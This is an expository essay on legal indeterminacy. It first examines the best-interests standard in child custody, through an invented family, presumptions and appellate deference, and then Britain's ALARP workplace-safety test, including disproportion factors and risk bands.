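In an invented example, Ruth and Daniel have separated, and each wants their six-year-old daughter Ella to live with them. Ruth worked part-time and did about 70% of the childcare. She has had treatment for depression since the separation and has moved to a flat near her parents, half an hour away. Daniel worked full-time but has now cut his hours, and he still lives in the family home beside Ella's school. Both are loving parents, and neither is a danger to her.

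Mnookin treats the judge's task as a problem of rational choice. The judge first lists the options: Ella could live with Ruth, live with Daniel, or divide her time. For each option the judge then lists the ways her life might turn out and estimates how probable each one is. Finally the judge gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it would be for Ella. An option's score is

*p*₁ × *u*₁ + *p*₂ × *u*₂ + … ,

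where each *p* is the probability of an outcome and each *u* is its utility. The best option is the one with the highest score.

The listing is easy, but estimating the probabilities is much harder, because Ruth's depression may or may not return, and Ella may settle quickly at a new school or be miserable there for years. Psychologists had several competing theories of how children develop, but none allowed confident predictions about one child's distant future. Buss (2014), in *An Off-Label Use of Parental Rights?*, notes that Mnookin could quote Anna Freud, a founder of child psychoanalysis, on how little such theories help predict what will happen to a particular child. Mnookin saw no improvement by 2014.

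Suppose a judge could foresee everything, and knew that Ella would be calm and close to her family if she lived with Ruth, and more ambitious and independent if she lived with Daniel. The judge would still have to decide which life is better, and people disagree about that. An adult litigant could settle the matter by saying what she wants and living with the result, but Ella is six, so the judge has to decide how much to value each outcome.

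These two sources of indeterminacy, unpredictable consequences and values without a common scale, were described earlier, and they usually occur together in custody cases. More research might improve the predictions, but it would not determine which values should guide the decision.

Mnookin did not think every case was indeterminate. If one home exposes a child to a substantial risk of serious harm soon, and the other home is safe and familiar, almost everyone will choose the safe one. People agree much more about what is very bad for children than about what is best. A judge can decide such a case without forecasting the child's adult life or relying on a theory of the good life. The hard cases involve families like Ella's, in which two adequate parents offer different advantages.

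Judges don't work through probabilities and utilities in practice, and Mnookin never claimed they did. In the 2014 article, he uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Slow thinking would require the probabilities and utilities in his analysis. Since nobody can supply them, a judge is likely to fall back on a visceral reaction to the two parents. An Iowa court acknowledged in 2010 that trial judges often leave a custody hearing with a "gut feeling" that one parent is the better fit and may struggle to explain it.

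### The cost of finding out

A judge unsure about Ella could order more reports and hear more witnesses. The philosopher Jon Elster argued in *Solomonic Judgments* (1987) that this can do more harm than a wrong decision would, because a custody fight takes months, sets the parents against each other and may put the child in the middle. He was willing to consider rough rules, or even a coin toss, as better for the child than a long search for the best parent.

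A simple formula shows when the argument works. Let *V* be how much better off the child would be with the better parent, *p* the chance that a full inquiry identifies that parent, and *h* the harm that the inquiry does. A coin picks the better parent half the time, so the inquiry beats the coin only if

(*p* − ½) × *V* > *h*.

Suppose a full hearing picks the better parent 65% of the time, and a coin flip 50%. The hearing is then worth holding only if the harm it does to the child is less than 15% of the difference in how well the child would do in the two homes. If a quick rule were right 60% of the time, the hearing would have to do less harm than 5% of that difference to be the better choice.

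The formula also shows that courts tend to put the most effort into cases where the choice between parents matters little. If one parent is far worse than the other, *V* is large, but a short inquiry will usually reveal it. Hearings are often longest when the parents are about equally good, because there is a lot of evidence on both sides, even though *V* is small.

Elster's argument has limits. A violent parent should not get an even chance of custody, so a court would still have to inquire into danger before tossing the coin. Separating parents also hurt their children by fighting outside court, so not all of the harm belongs in *h*. And a coin toss would give more bargaining power to a parent with a weak claim, who could demand money for not insisting on it. Mnookin also considered a coin toss in 1975 and thought most people's revulsion at the idea might reflect the value they place on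 being heard.

English law accepts part of the point by requiring courts to start from the principle that delay in deciding about a child is likely to harm the child.

### What decides cases

Legislatures have tried to make the standard more definite by listing what judges must consider. Section 402 of the Uniform Marriage and Divorce Act, an American model statute quoted in *Discretion, Rules, and Law*, requires a court to consider all relevant factors, including the wishes of the parents and the child, the child's relationships with significant people, the child's adjustment to home, school and community, and everyone's mental and physical health. The court may not consider a parent's conduct that does not affect the parent's relationship with the child, which usually rules out considering an affair.

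The welfare checklist in England's Children Act is similar. It covers the child's wishes (in light of age and understanding), needs, background, and any harm the child has suffered or is at risk of suffering. The court must also consider the likely effect of a change in circumstances, how capable each parent is of meeting the child's needs, and what orders it can make.

Lists like these ensure that lawyers cover the same topics, but they don't assign them weights. Suppose a judge scores each parent out of ten. On closeness to Ella, Ruth gets 9 and Daniel 7; on stability, Ruth gets 5 and Daniel 8. Ruth comes out ahead only if closeness counts for more than 60% of the total. If the judge is slightly more optimistic about Ruth's health and gives her 6 for stability, that threshold falls to 50%. Two conscientious judges could therefore agree on every fact about this family but send Ella to different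 homes because they weigh closeness and stability differently.

Scott and Emery (2014), in *Gender Politics and Child Custody*, call this incommensurability, meaning that the factors have no common measure. They add that a judge may not be able to establish the scores either, because most of family life happens in private. Ruth may know that Daniel ignored Ella for years, but she will find it hard to prove to a stranger unless the neglect was extreme. The standard makes this worse by inviting evidence about the quality of each parent's relationship with the child, which is hard to verify, especially during a bitter divorce. Some courts treat heavy reliance on one factor as a legal error, which rules out the simplest way of making decisions predictable.

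#### Presumptions

A presumption settles a case in advance unless someone proves that the case is an exception. In custody disputes, courts once favored fathers, later the spouse who was not at fault in the divorce, and after that mothers, particularly those of young children. By 1975 American states were rapidly replacing the preference for mothers with a neutral best-interests test.

The preference for mothers was easy to apply, but it conflicted with equal treatment of men and women. In *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that treated all unmarried fathers as unfit. Buss points out that separating parents now have an equal right to claim custody, so the hard comparison is unavoidable if they cannot agree.

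Modern presumptions are neutral in their wording. A primary-caretaker presumption, which West Virginia's highest court adopted in *Garska v. McCoy* (1981), gives custody to the parent who did most of the daily care, if that parent is fit. A joint-custody presumption gives each parent equal time. Fathers' groups have typically promoted bills that let a parent defeat this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that equal time would be bad for the child. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model rules, prefers an approximation rule, which divides the child's future time roughly as the parents divided the care before they separated.

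The outcome for Ella depends heavily on which of these her state has chosen.

| Device | What the court has to establish | Ella's nights with Ruth, out of every 14 |
|---|---|---|
| List of factors | Each parent's strengths, and how much each one matters | Most or few, depending on the judge's weights |
| Primary-caretaker presumption | Who did most of the daily care, and whether that parent is fit | Most, with visits to Daniel |
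| Joint-custody presumption | Whether there is strong evidence against equal time | 7 |
| Approximation rule | How the parents shared the care in the past | About 10 |

The facts about Ella are the same in every row. West Virginia has used all three of the narrower rules. It replaced the primary-caretaker presumption with approximation, and in 2022 it replaced approximation with a presumption of equal time. A family much like Ella's could have received each of the last three results there within about forty years.

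A narrower rule makes the result easier to predict because the judge has an easier question to answer, but that question may have little to do with the child. For example, giving custody to the parent whose name comes first in the alphabet would be perfectly predictable but unrelated to the child's interests. Past caretaking is a better proxy, since the parent who did the work probably knows the child well, and pediatricians, teachers and neighbors can often confirm who did it. Katharine Bartlett, one of the scholars behind the Institute's rule, defended it on another ground in Women's eNews' *New Guidelines Issued for Granting Child Custody* (2002), saying that it continues "what the parents have already decided for themselves" and leaves judges less room to impose their own values. But Ruth and Daniel chose their arrangement for a marriage in which Daniel worked long hours, and neither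 was choosing what should happen after a divorce.

#### Experts, bargains and appeals

Where the law leaves the comparison open, judges often turn to psychologists and other mental-health professionals, who interview the family and recommend an arrangement. Scott and Emery think this confidence is misplaced, because clinical testimony in custody cases often fails even minimal standards of scientific validity and clinicians have no special skill at getting reliable information from divorcing parents. Training in psychology also doesn't teach clinicians how much weight to give stability relative to closeness. A report can still decide the case, because an uncertain judge can adopt its recommendation. When both lawyers expect the judge to do so, their clients have a reason to settle on the same terms. The reports therefore increase agreement but don't necessarily make the outcomes more accurate.

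Most separating parents never reach a judge. In England, most make their own arrangements (Hitchings, Fowler and Sharley, 2025, *Repealing the presumption of parental involvement in private child care law cases*). Mnookin and the psychologist Eleanor Maccoby followed about 1,100 divorcing families in California for *Dividing the Child* (1992), and a judge decided custody in fewer than 2% of them. Singer (2014) describes a broader shift in the United States from courtroom contests to negotiation as the preferred way to resolve custody disputes.

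The standard still affects these bargains, because each parent compares an offer with what a court might do. Scholars disagree about whether a vague standard leads to more trials or more settlements. Under the settlement model described for negligence, it should produce more trials, because both parents can expect to win. Mnookin feared this in 1975. Buss considers it equally possible that the uncertainty frightens parents into settling. If so, the more frightened parent will concede more. A mother who could not bear even a small risk of losing her daughter might give up child support that a court would have awarded her, and the agreement would look voluntary.

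Appeals do little to make judges consistent. In *G v G* (1985), the House of Lords held that an English appeal court should not overturn a custody decision merely because it would have decided differently. It should intervene only when the judge has gone outside the "generous ambit within which a reasonable disagreement is possible". American appeal courts similarly ask whether the trial judge abused a broad discretion. This deference is sensible because the trial judge saw the parents give evidence, and a second hearing would prolong the child's uncertainty by months. But it means that a decision for either Ruth or Daniel would probably survive an appeal. A low rate of successful appeals is therefore poor evidence that different judges would decide the same case the same way, though it does show that they rarely make indefensible decisions.

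### How far deciders agree

Measuring consistency properly requires several people to decide the same case. Mnookin's critique drew on an early example from foster care, in which three experienced professionals independently read the same files and decided whether each child should go into care or stay at home with support. All three agreed on fewer than half of the children.

That is better than chance, since three people tossing coins would all agree only a quarter of the time. When three people choose between two options and are not unanimous, exactly one of the three pairs agrees. Unanimity in half the cases would therefore mean that an average pair agreed in two thirds of them. The actual rate for pairs was somewhat lower, and below the 78% agreement between judges and juries in civil trials. The comparison is rough, because reading a file is different from hearing witnesses, and because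 an agency was already considering these children for care, so the plainest cases had probably been removed.

Newer research on child protection uses a natural experiment. Agencies often assign cases to whichever investigator is next in line, so investigators see similar mixes of families, yet some recommend removal much more often than others. Whether a borderline child goes into care therefore depends partly on which investigator gets the case. Joseph Doyle (2007) used these differences in Illinois and found that borderline children tended to do better if they stayed at home. Max Gross and Jason Baron (2022) used the same method in Michigan and found that removal improved children's safety and school results. The two states and periods differ, and foster care in Michigan was often a short stay followed by a return home. Still, if researchers with thousands of cases and years of follow-up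 reach opposite conclusions about the average borderline child, a judge has little hope of predicting what will happen to a particular child.

There is less data on custody judges themselves. The psychologist Andrea Miller (2019) gave hundreds of American trial judges a hypothetical custody dispute and found that their attitudes to traditional gender roles influenced how they divided the child's time. Judicial experience did not remove the effect. This fits Mnookin's prediction that judges would have to supply the missing values. Bartlett, in a review of statutes and recent cases summarized in Law and Contemporary Problems' *Abstracts and Papers*, concludes that the standard will keep producing subjective and inconsistent results unless courts give priority to past caretaking.

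As with negligence, people agree more than these disputed cases suggest. But negligence lawyers can often predict the outcome of a typical case from the custom of a trade or a long line of similar accidents, while the best-interests standard gives the least help in the ordinary contested custody case, where two fit parents have competing claims.

### The limit on state intervention

If courts applied the best-interests standard to every family, no family would be secure, because some other household could almost always offer a child more money, more patience or a better school. The law therefore lets courts apply the standard only after some other condition has been met.

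In a private dispute, the state becomes involved because the parents cannot agree and have asked it to choose between them. Once the judge has chosen, the state normally withdraws. In child protection cases, the state itself proposes to take the child from parents who object. Mnookin argued that an open-ended standard is much more dangerous in these cases, since it lets social workers and judges remove children from homes they merely disapprove of. He proposed that the state should remove a child only if the child faced "immediate and substantial danger" and the state had no reasonable way of protecting the child at home.

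American constitutional law moved in a similar direction, as Buss shows. In *Stanley v. Illinois*, Peter Stanley had lived on and off with his children and their mother. When she died, the state took the children without showing that he was a bad parent. The Supreme Court held that the state first had to prove him unfit. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the Court added that a judge may not assume that the interests of parent and child conflict until the state has established unfitness. It also required stronger proof than the usual balance of probabilities before a court permanently ends a parent's rights.

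*Troxel v. Granville* (2000) applied a similar idea to a family dispute. A Washington statute let courts grant anyone visits with a child, over the parents' objections, if the visits would serve the child's best interests. A trial judge ordered visits with two grandparents, recalling how much he had enjoyed staying with his own. The Supreme Court ruled for the mother. A judge's belief that he could make a better decision was not enough to override the decision of a fit parent.

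In a 2013 dissent that Mnookin quotes, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that courts do not ask whether it is best for a child to stay with their parents. Sometimes it is not, he wrote, but "parents have their rights, no less than children do."

In England, a court can place a child in a local authority's care only if the child is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm, and the cause is either care worse than one could reasonably expect from a parent or the child being beyond parental control. The judge considers what would be best for the child only after the authority has proved both conditions. In *Re L* (2007), Mr Justice Hedley wrote that society must tolerate very diverse standards of parenting, including "the eccentric, the barely adequate and the inconsistent".

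The threshold is itself open-textured, since a judge must decide what counts as significant harm and what to expect of a reasonable parent. Buss warns that middle-class judges may read their own values into words like "necessary" and "reasonable" just as easily as into "best". But the threshold keeps most families from ever facing the best-interests standard, and it keeps the child at home when the evidence is unclear. As a result, some children remain with parents who will harm them. The law allows this risk partly because people agree more about serious harm than about the best upbringing, and partly because a power to improve every childhood would be too easy to abuse.

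### Why the standard survives

Legal scholars have criticized the best-interests standard almost since American states adopted it, yet it has outlasted most proposals to replace it. Scott and Emery offer two explanations for its survival, neither of which relies much on the standard's merits.

Their political explanation is a deadlock between groups representing fathers and mothers. Any precise rule visibly favors one side, while the vague standard lets legislators avoid choosing, because nobody can object to doing what is best for children. Fathers' groups have campaigned for joint custody since the 1970s, and women's groups and domestic-violence organizations have opposed it. In California, fathers won a 1980 statute that some people read as preferring joint custody. Women's groups secured a revision in 1988 stating that the law contained no such preference, and in 2005 a coalition that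 included lawyers' and judges' organizations helped defeat a bill for equal time. Women's groups favored a primary-caretaker rule but put little effort into passing one. Minnesota's supreme court had created such a rule, but the legislature abolished it in 1989 and restored the best-interests standard.

In *Who Knows What Is Best for Children?* (2014), Kimberly Emery and Robert Emery likewise see the changing statutory definitions of best interests as products of this contest rather than progress toward an answer.

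Judges defend the standard even though they see it fail, and the deadlock does not explain why. Scott and Emery attribute their support to their faith in mental-health experts. As long as judges believe a psychologist can find out what is best for Ella, the standard does not look empty to them.

Defenders reply that families differ too much for rules. A record of past caretaking leaves out a parent's recent recovery from addiction, or a child's new closeness to a father who used to travel. A court can take account of such facts, which a legislature writing years earlier could not know. This is Kaplow's case for standards. It persuaded the Iowa Supreme Court, which in 2007 spoke well of the approximation rule but objected that it would keep judges from considering anything besides past care. *Defining 'Best Interest'* (Newman, 2003) gives a more modest defense. It argues that a court needs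 some standard when two parents have equal claims, and that although "best interest" has no content of its own, the criteria courts have built around it make decisions somewhat predictable.

Scott and Emery accept that families are complicated. They concede that an all-knowing judge might well do better with discretion, but argue that real judges cannot verify the evidence or weigh it reliably. The critics seem right about this. Kaplow's argument for standards depends on the adjudicator learning something useful from the details of a case, and the evidence on consistency gives little reason to think that custody judges learn enough. The critics' claim that a narrower rule would be better for children is weaker, since the advantages they can point to are mostly easier proof and less fighting.

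The political deadlock that Scott and Emery use to explain the standard's survival has also broken in some states, though not in favor of the rule they prefer. Kentucky adopted a presumption of equal time in 2018, and Arkansas, West Virginia and Florida followed between 2021 and 2023. In any case, if a standard can survive because legislators find it convenient, its long survival is weak evidence that it works.

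England has recently been moving in the opposite direction, from a presumption back to the open standard. Since 2014, English courts have had to presume, unless the evidence shows otherwise, that a parent's involvement in a child's life will further the child's welfare. The presumption applies only to parents who can be involved safely and does not require any particular division of time. Neil Graham, a family lawyer writing in the *Law Gazette*, traces the campaign against it to Claire Throssell. Her sons Jack and Paul, aged 12 and nine, were killed by their father in 2014 after a court had allowed him five unsupervised hours a week with them.

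A government review published in October 2025 examined 32 academic papers and 245 unpublished judgments. It found that involvement with both parents was generally good for children where there was no risk of harm. But judges ordered direct contact very often, sometimes despite signs of high risk, which the review attributed partly to the presumption. If that is right, the judges' decisions were fairly consistent but sometimes dangerous. The review also found little or no evidence about how children fare when courts order minimal or no contact with a parent, so judges knew much more about one option than the other.

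Critics of repeal answer that judges could already set the presumption aside when the evidence justified it. They also fear that parents will negotiate more rigidly once the law stops favoring both parents' involvement.

Clause 17 of the Courts and Tribunals Bill would abolish the presumption, and courts would start from a neutral position, according to New Law Journal's *Bill to repeal presumption of parental involvement* (2026). The House of Commons passed the bill on 13 October 2026. The House of Lords held its report stage on 1 December, according to the official record, UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). As of 2 December, the bill still needed a third reading in the Lords and royal assent, so the presumption remained law. The Transparency Project's *Repeal of the presumption of parental involvement* (2026), a commentary from a charity that explains family courts to the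 public, predicts that the repeal will not dramatically change decisions, because courts have cited the presumption less often since an official report criticized it in 2020.

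## Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

Unlike a custody judge, who chooses between a few homes, a safety engineer could keep adding precautions indefinitely, because almost any machine could have another guard, alarm or backup. British law requires employers to add precautions until further ones are no longer "reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most British workplaces, has published detailed accounts of how its inspectors apply these words.

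### The two scales

The phrase got its modern meaning from a lawsuit over a mining accident. Part of an underground road collapsed and killed a man named Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr, the Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that doing so had not been reasonably practicable.

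In 1949 the Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out the precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant in comparison. The Board could not show such a disproportion. Timber already supported half of the stretch that collapsed, and the cost of securing the rest would have been small compared with the danger.

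Parliament later built the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 around the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually say ALARP, and HSE treats the two expressions as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting.

### Three bands of risk

On its own, weighing risk against sacrifice would permit a very dangerous job if making it safer were expensive enough. The regulator's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) avoids this by sorting risks into three bands.

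| Band | Worker's risk of death per year | Public's risk of death per year | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Maintain the controls; HSE does not usually press for more |

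The bands originated in the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) traces them to Sir Frank Layfield's 1987 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Suffolk. Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. HSE did so in 1988 and extended the scheme to all industries in 2001.

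HSE chose the numbers by judgement rather than deriving them from a theory. It judged that a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 was about the most a large group of workers could tolerate for much of their working lives, drawing on international agreements and on the activities hardest to make safe. It set the limit for the public ten times lower because other people impose the risk on them. One in a million is roughly the yearly risk of death from electricity, which people accept without much thought. It is also tiny compared with the background risk of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

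HSE describes these figures as guidelines to be used with common sense. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), points out that they have no statutory force. However, a chemical site that prefers its own criteria usually has to show that they are at least as strict as HSE's.

The upper limits seldom determine the outcome, so most decisions depend on the open-textured part of the scheme. In 1999/2000 the average risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing other than at sea, 1 in 15,000 in mining and 1 in 21,000 in construction. Even service workers, at about 1 in 389,000, were in the middle band.

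### Making an ALARP decision

#### Good practice first

An inspector usually begins by comparing an employer's precautions with recognised good practice, meaning the standards HSE accepts as satisfying the law for that kind of risk. HSE settles these standards in discussion with employers, trade associations, unions and safety professionals. An employer who wants to do something different must show that the alternative controls the risk at least as well. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, comparison with good practice is enough in the great majority of cases.

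HSE assumes that the people who agreed the good practice have already weighed lives against money, so nobody has to do so at this stage. In Kaplow's terms, good practice gives a standard much of its content in advance, though an employer can still argue for an alternative. Good practice is also more than the kind of custom the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* could cite, because HSE has to examine a practice before it counts. A practice followed by only a few unusually cautious firms does not raise the legal minimum for everyone else.

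#### What else could reduce the risk?

If no good practice exists for a new technology, or if it doesn't fit a complicated site, the employer lists further measures. HSE's now-withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, reduced the task to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" HSE's current instructions still require employers to consider all the options when good practice falls short.

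Employers must adopt every reasonably practicable measure, so they cannot choose a cheap one and ignore a better one that also meets this standard. When they weigh a measure's benefit, they must subtract any new risk it creates. For example, storing a chemical in drums instead of a large tank may protect the neighbors but expose workers to more risk each time they change a drum.

#### Cost, benefit and the factor

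Suppose a machine operator has a 1 in 2,000 risk of death each year, even though the factory follows good practice. A new guard would cut the risk to 1 in 10,000 and last for 20 years. The expected number of deaths it prevents is

(1/2,000 − 1/10,000) × 20 = 0.008.

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, a guard expected to prevent 0.008 deaths has a benefit of 0.008 × £2 million, or £16,000. With a disproportion factor of 3, the employer must buy the guard unless it costs more than £48,000.

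The £2 million is an assumption. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives the current official figure as £2,264,000 per fatal injury in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 represents the human loss, and the rest covers items such as lost output and legal costs. Using this figure, the benefit rises to about £18,100 and the most the employer must spend rises to about £54,300.

HSE's 2001 explanation of this kind of valuation used a value of £1 million for preventing one death, which meant that an average person would pay about £10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. A hundred thousand such people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death among them, so the valuation does not put a price on any particular person.

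A full analysis would also discount later benefits, because people prefer to have benefits sooner. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives an effective rate of 1.5% a year for safety benefits. If the benefits arrive at the end of each year, discounting reduces the guard's benefit to about £15,500 and the spending limit to about £46,600.

Costs include installation, maintenance and lost production, and savings such as fewer breakdowns are subtracted from them. The extra cost of a luxury version doesn't count if a standard one would work as well. The employer's ability to pay doesn't count either, so a struggling factory has to buy the same guard as a profitable one. But an old factory may not have to install a safety system that a new one would need, because fitting it to existing equipment can cost far more than designing it in.

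The factor of 3 comes from HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, which suggested factors of up to 3 for workers, 2 for members of the public at low risk and 10 for those at high risk. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which contains HSE's current instructions to inspectors of major hazards, gives a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable band and at least 10 at the edge of the unacceptable band. Inspectors use professional judgment between those points.

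| Factor | Most the employer must spend on the guard |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit test) | £18,100 |
| 2 | £36,200 |
| 3 | £54,300 |
| 10 | £181,100 |

*Undiscounted, at £2,264,000 per death prevented.*

A £40,000 guard passes at a factor of 3 but fails at 2. The operator's risk is half the limit for workers, so an inspector could reasonably argue for a factor above 3. With the guard in place, the risk is 1 in 10,000, which is still in the middle band, so the employer has to consider the next measure on the list.

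#### Recording the reasons

The employer then writes down why the remaining measures are not reasonably practicable. Operators of major hazards often do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A team of inspectors judges the argument, and meets the operator to discuss it when many lives could be at risk. An employer who relies on a calculation should test how much the result changes when the assumptions change. HSE will not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument, or as a reason for falling below good practice.

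### The difference from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

An ordinary cost-benefit test, like the Hand formula in negligence, would require the guard only if it cost less than £18,100. Under ALARP, the employer must install it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate, so some required measures cost more than the harm they are expected to prevent.

At a factor of 3, an employer may have to spend almost £6.8 million for each death prevented. The same money would save at least three lives if spent on road schemes that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but an employer who doesn't fit a machine guard doesn't put the savings into road safety. Fairness also matters, because the owner keeps the savings while the operator takes the risk. HSE calls this weighting a "transparent bias" toward safety and adds that estimates of risk and cost are often too uncertain to justify a precise balance.

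The bias also makes it hard to remove precautions. In *Is there a balance between safety and costs?*, Gilmartin advises the rail industry that it is extremely hard to justify making safety worse to save money. HSE does allow companies to remove precautions in some cases, for instance when new evidence shows that a substance is much less toxic than people had thought. A company that has voluntarily exceeded good practice may also return to the ordinary standard.

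### Why the employer has to prove it

In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the defendant was careless. In Mrs. Edwards's case, the road had not been secure, so the Board had to show that making it secure was not reasonably practicable. Section 40 of the 1974 Act likewise puts the burden on the employer in criminal cases. Once the prosecution proves that an employer failed to ensure safety, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

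Criminal defendants do not normally have to prove their innocence, so a convicted employer in *R v Davies* (2002) challenged the rule that employers must prove it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal upheld the rule. It reasoned that the employer had chosen to run a regulated business and was in a much better position than the prosecution to know what precautions had been available and what they would have cost.

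The burden of proof decides many cases that the wording of a standard does not settle. By assigning that burden, lawmakers in workplace safety and child protection decided in advance which mistake they would rather make. If nobody can say whether the cost of a guard is grossly disproportionate, the employer has failed to prove it and must install the guard. In child protection, the state has to prove significant harm, so unclear evidence usually leaves the child at home.

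HSE does not normally expect employers to guard against events that are not reasonably foreseeable, such as the collapse of a sound, well-maintained building. However, an operator whose plant could cause a catastrophe may have to consider a severe earthquake. Employers are also responsible only for risks they control. A rail company does not have to consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous, because it cannot predict or control how people will travel.

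The Taskforce makes a similar complaint about nuclear regulation. Delaying a reactor means burning more gas, which harms health and the climate, but regulators cannot take that into account in individual decisions. HSE said in 2001 that governments could properly consider such effects when they set policy. Leaving these effects to governments gives employers a question they can answer, but it also means that a measure can pass the ALARP test and still make people less safe overall.

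### Accidents that kill many people

An individual's risk does not depend on how many others share it. If an explosion that would kill everyone on a housing estate is expected once in 100,000 years, each resident has a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying that way each year, whether the estate has five residents or 500. HSE therefore also considers societal risk, which accounts for how many people an accident could kill.

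For a single major industrial site, HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based this benchmark on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers decided that the risk remaining after safety improvements and a debate in Parliament was just tolerable. HSE warned that the benchmark might not suit other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

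One benchmark does not cover accidents of other sizes, so the withdrawn guidance for chemical sites assumed that an accident that would kill ten times as many people should be ten times rarer. An accident that kills 500 or more people is then intolerable if it is expected more than once in 50,000 years. This treats one accident with 500 deaths as equivalent to ten accidents with 50 deaths each. Many people would find the single disaster worse, but HSE noted that research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight in the formula.

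Inspectors pay more attention to some people at risk, such as those in schools or hospitals, because they are harder to evacuate. When an accident could be very serious and the science is too uncertain to show that a measure would cost too much, inspectors apply the precautionary principle and expect the employer to adopt measures that look reasonable on their face. Cost-benefit calculations therefore have the least influence in some of the cases where the most people could die.

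### Disputes about the test

#### How much is "gross"?

Courts have never said how large a disproportion has to be before it is gross, and HSE has no formula for it. The withdrawn guidance said it was unclear how the factor should rise with risk. Suppose the factor climbs from 2 at the bottom of the middle band to 10 at the top. If it rises in a straight line with the risk, it is about 6 for the machine operator, and the employer must spend up to £109,000. If it rises by the same amount each time the risk multiplies by ten, which HSE's instructions also allow, it is about 9, and the limit is £167,000.

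Even the word "gross" is disputed. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a Supreme Court case about knitting workers' hearing loss, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, which required employers only to do what was reasonably practicable. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) welcomed the Taskforce's proposal to replace the test with a "proportionate" standard. Nail's law firm had submitted a nearly identical proposal to the Taskforce. The change might remove a disputed word, but it would weaken the bias toward safety, and "proportionate" is no more precise than "grossly disproportionate".

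The government chose to define the old term for the nuclear industry. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promised to consult by the summer and finish any changes by the end of the year. They also asked an expert panel to clarify by June what "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" mean for nuclear sites. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports a Centre for British Progress analysis that found this clarification was more than 90 days late by 30 September.

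HSE's best reply is that the factor rarely matters. Good practice settles most decisions, and the answer is obvious in many others. For example, spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 is not. The factor matters mainly when good practice doesn't settle the decision and costs are a few times greater than benefits.

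Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), however, found a "lack of consistency in how reasonable practicability is tested" and recommended more training. Godfrey and Hines later reported that about 400 people had registered for an online course, with positive feedback. They expected consistency to improve, but the number of registrations doesn't show whether it has.

Stanley and colleagues found that chemical companies often set risk targets incorrectly. Some assumed that if a 1 in 100,000 risk is tolerable for one person, each of ten people may face only a 1 in a million risk. But the limit for an individual does not depend on how many others are exposed. Mistakes like this can lead a company to buy an expensive safety system it does not need, and other errors can leave a plant without a system it does need. Even where the standard is clear, people applying it can disagree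 because some have misunderstood the method.

#### Weak estimates

HSE tells its inspectors that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the real risk to the operator is ten times lower than estimated, the guard is worth about £1,800, and with a disproportion factor of 3 the employer would have to spend only £5,400. The employer could then easily justify refusing a £40,000 guard that had looked compulsory. An error of this size can matter more than the choice between disproportion factors of 3 and 10.

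The monetary value of reducing risks to life and health is also uncertain. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026) notes that government departments estimate it in different ways, and proposes a common framework to make their decisions consistent.

The procedure has some protection against unreliable numbers, because employers must use cautious estimates and inspectors treat a factor of 2 as possibly no different from 1. By design, this protection leads to unnecessary spending more often than to missing precautions.

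#### Too strict or too weak?

The Taskforce argues that ALARP has become too strict in the nuclear industry. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public. It gets this figure by dividing the one-in-a-million risk by the risk per sievert in a standard model, where each sievert of radiation adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

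ONR treats the target as the point where its inspectors stop pressing for improvements, but the Taskforce found that both companies and regulators treat it as something to achieve. HSE's nuclear inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, lowered some dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had barely changed. Expectations of good practice can keep rising in the same way when each new plant becomes the standard for the next.

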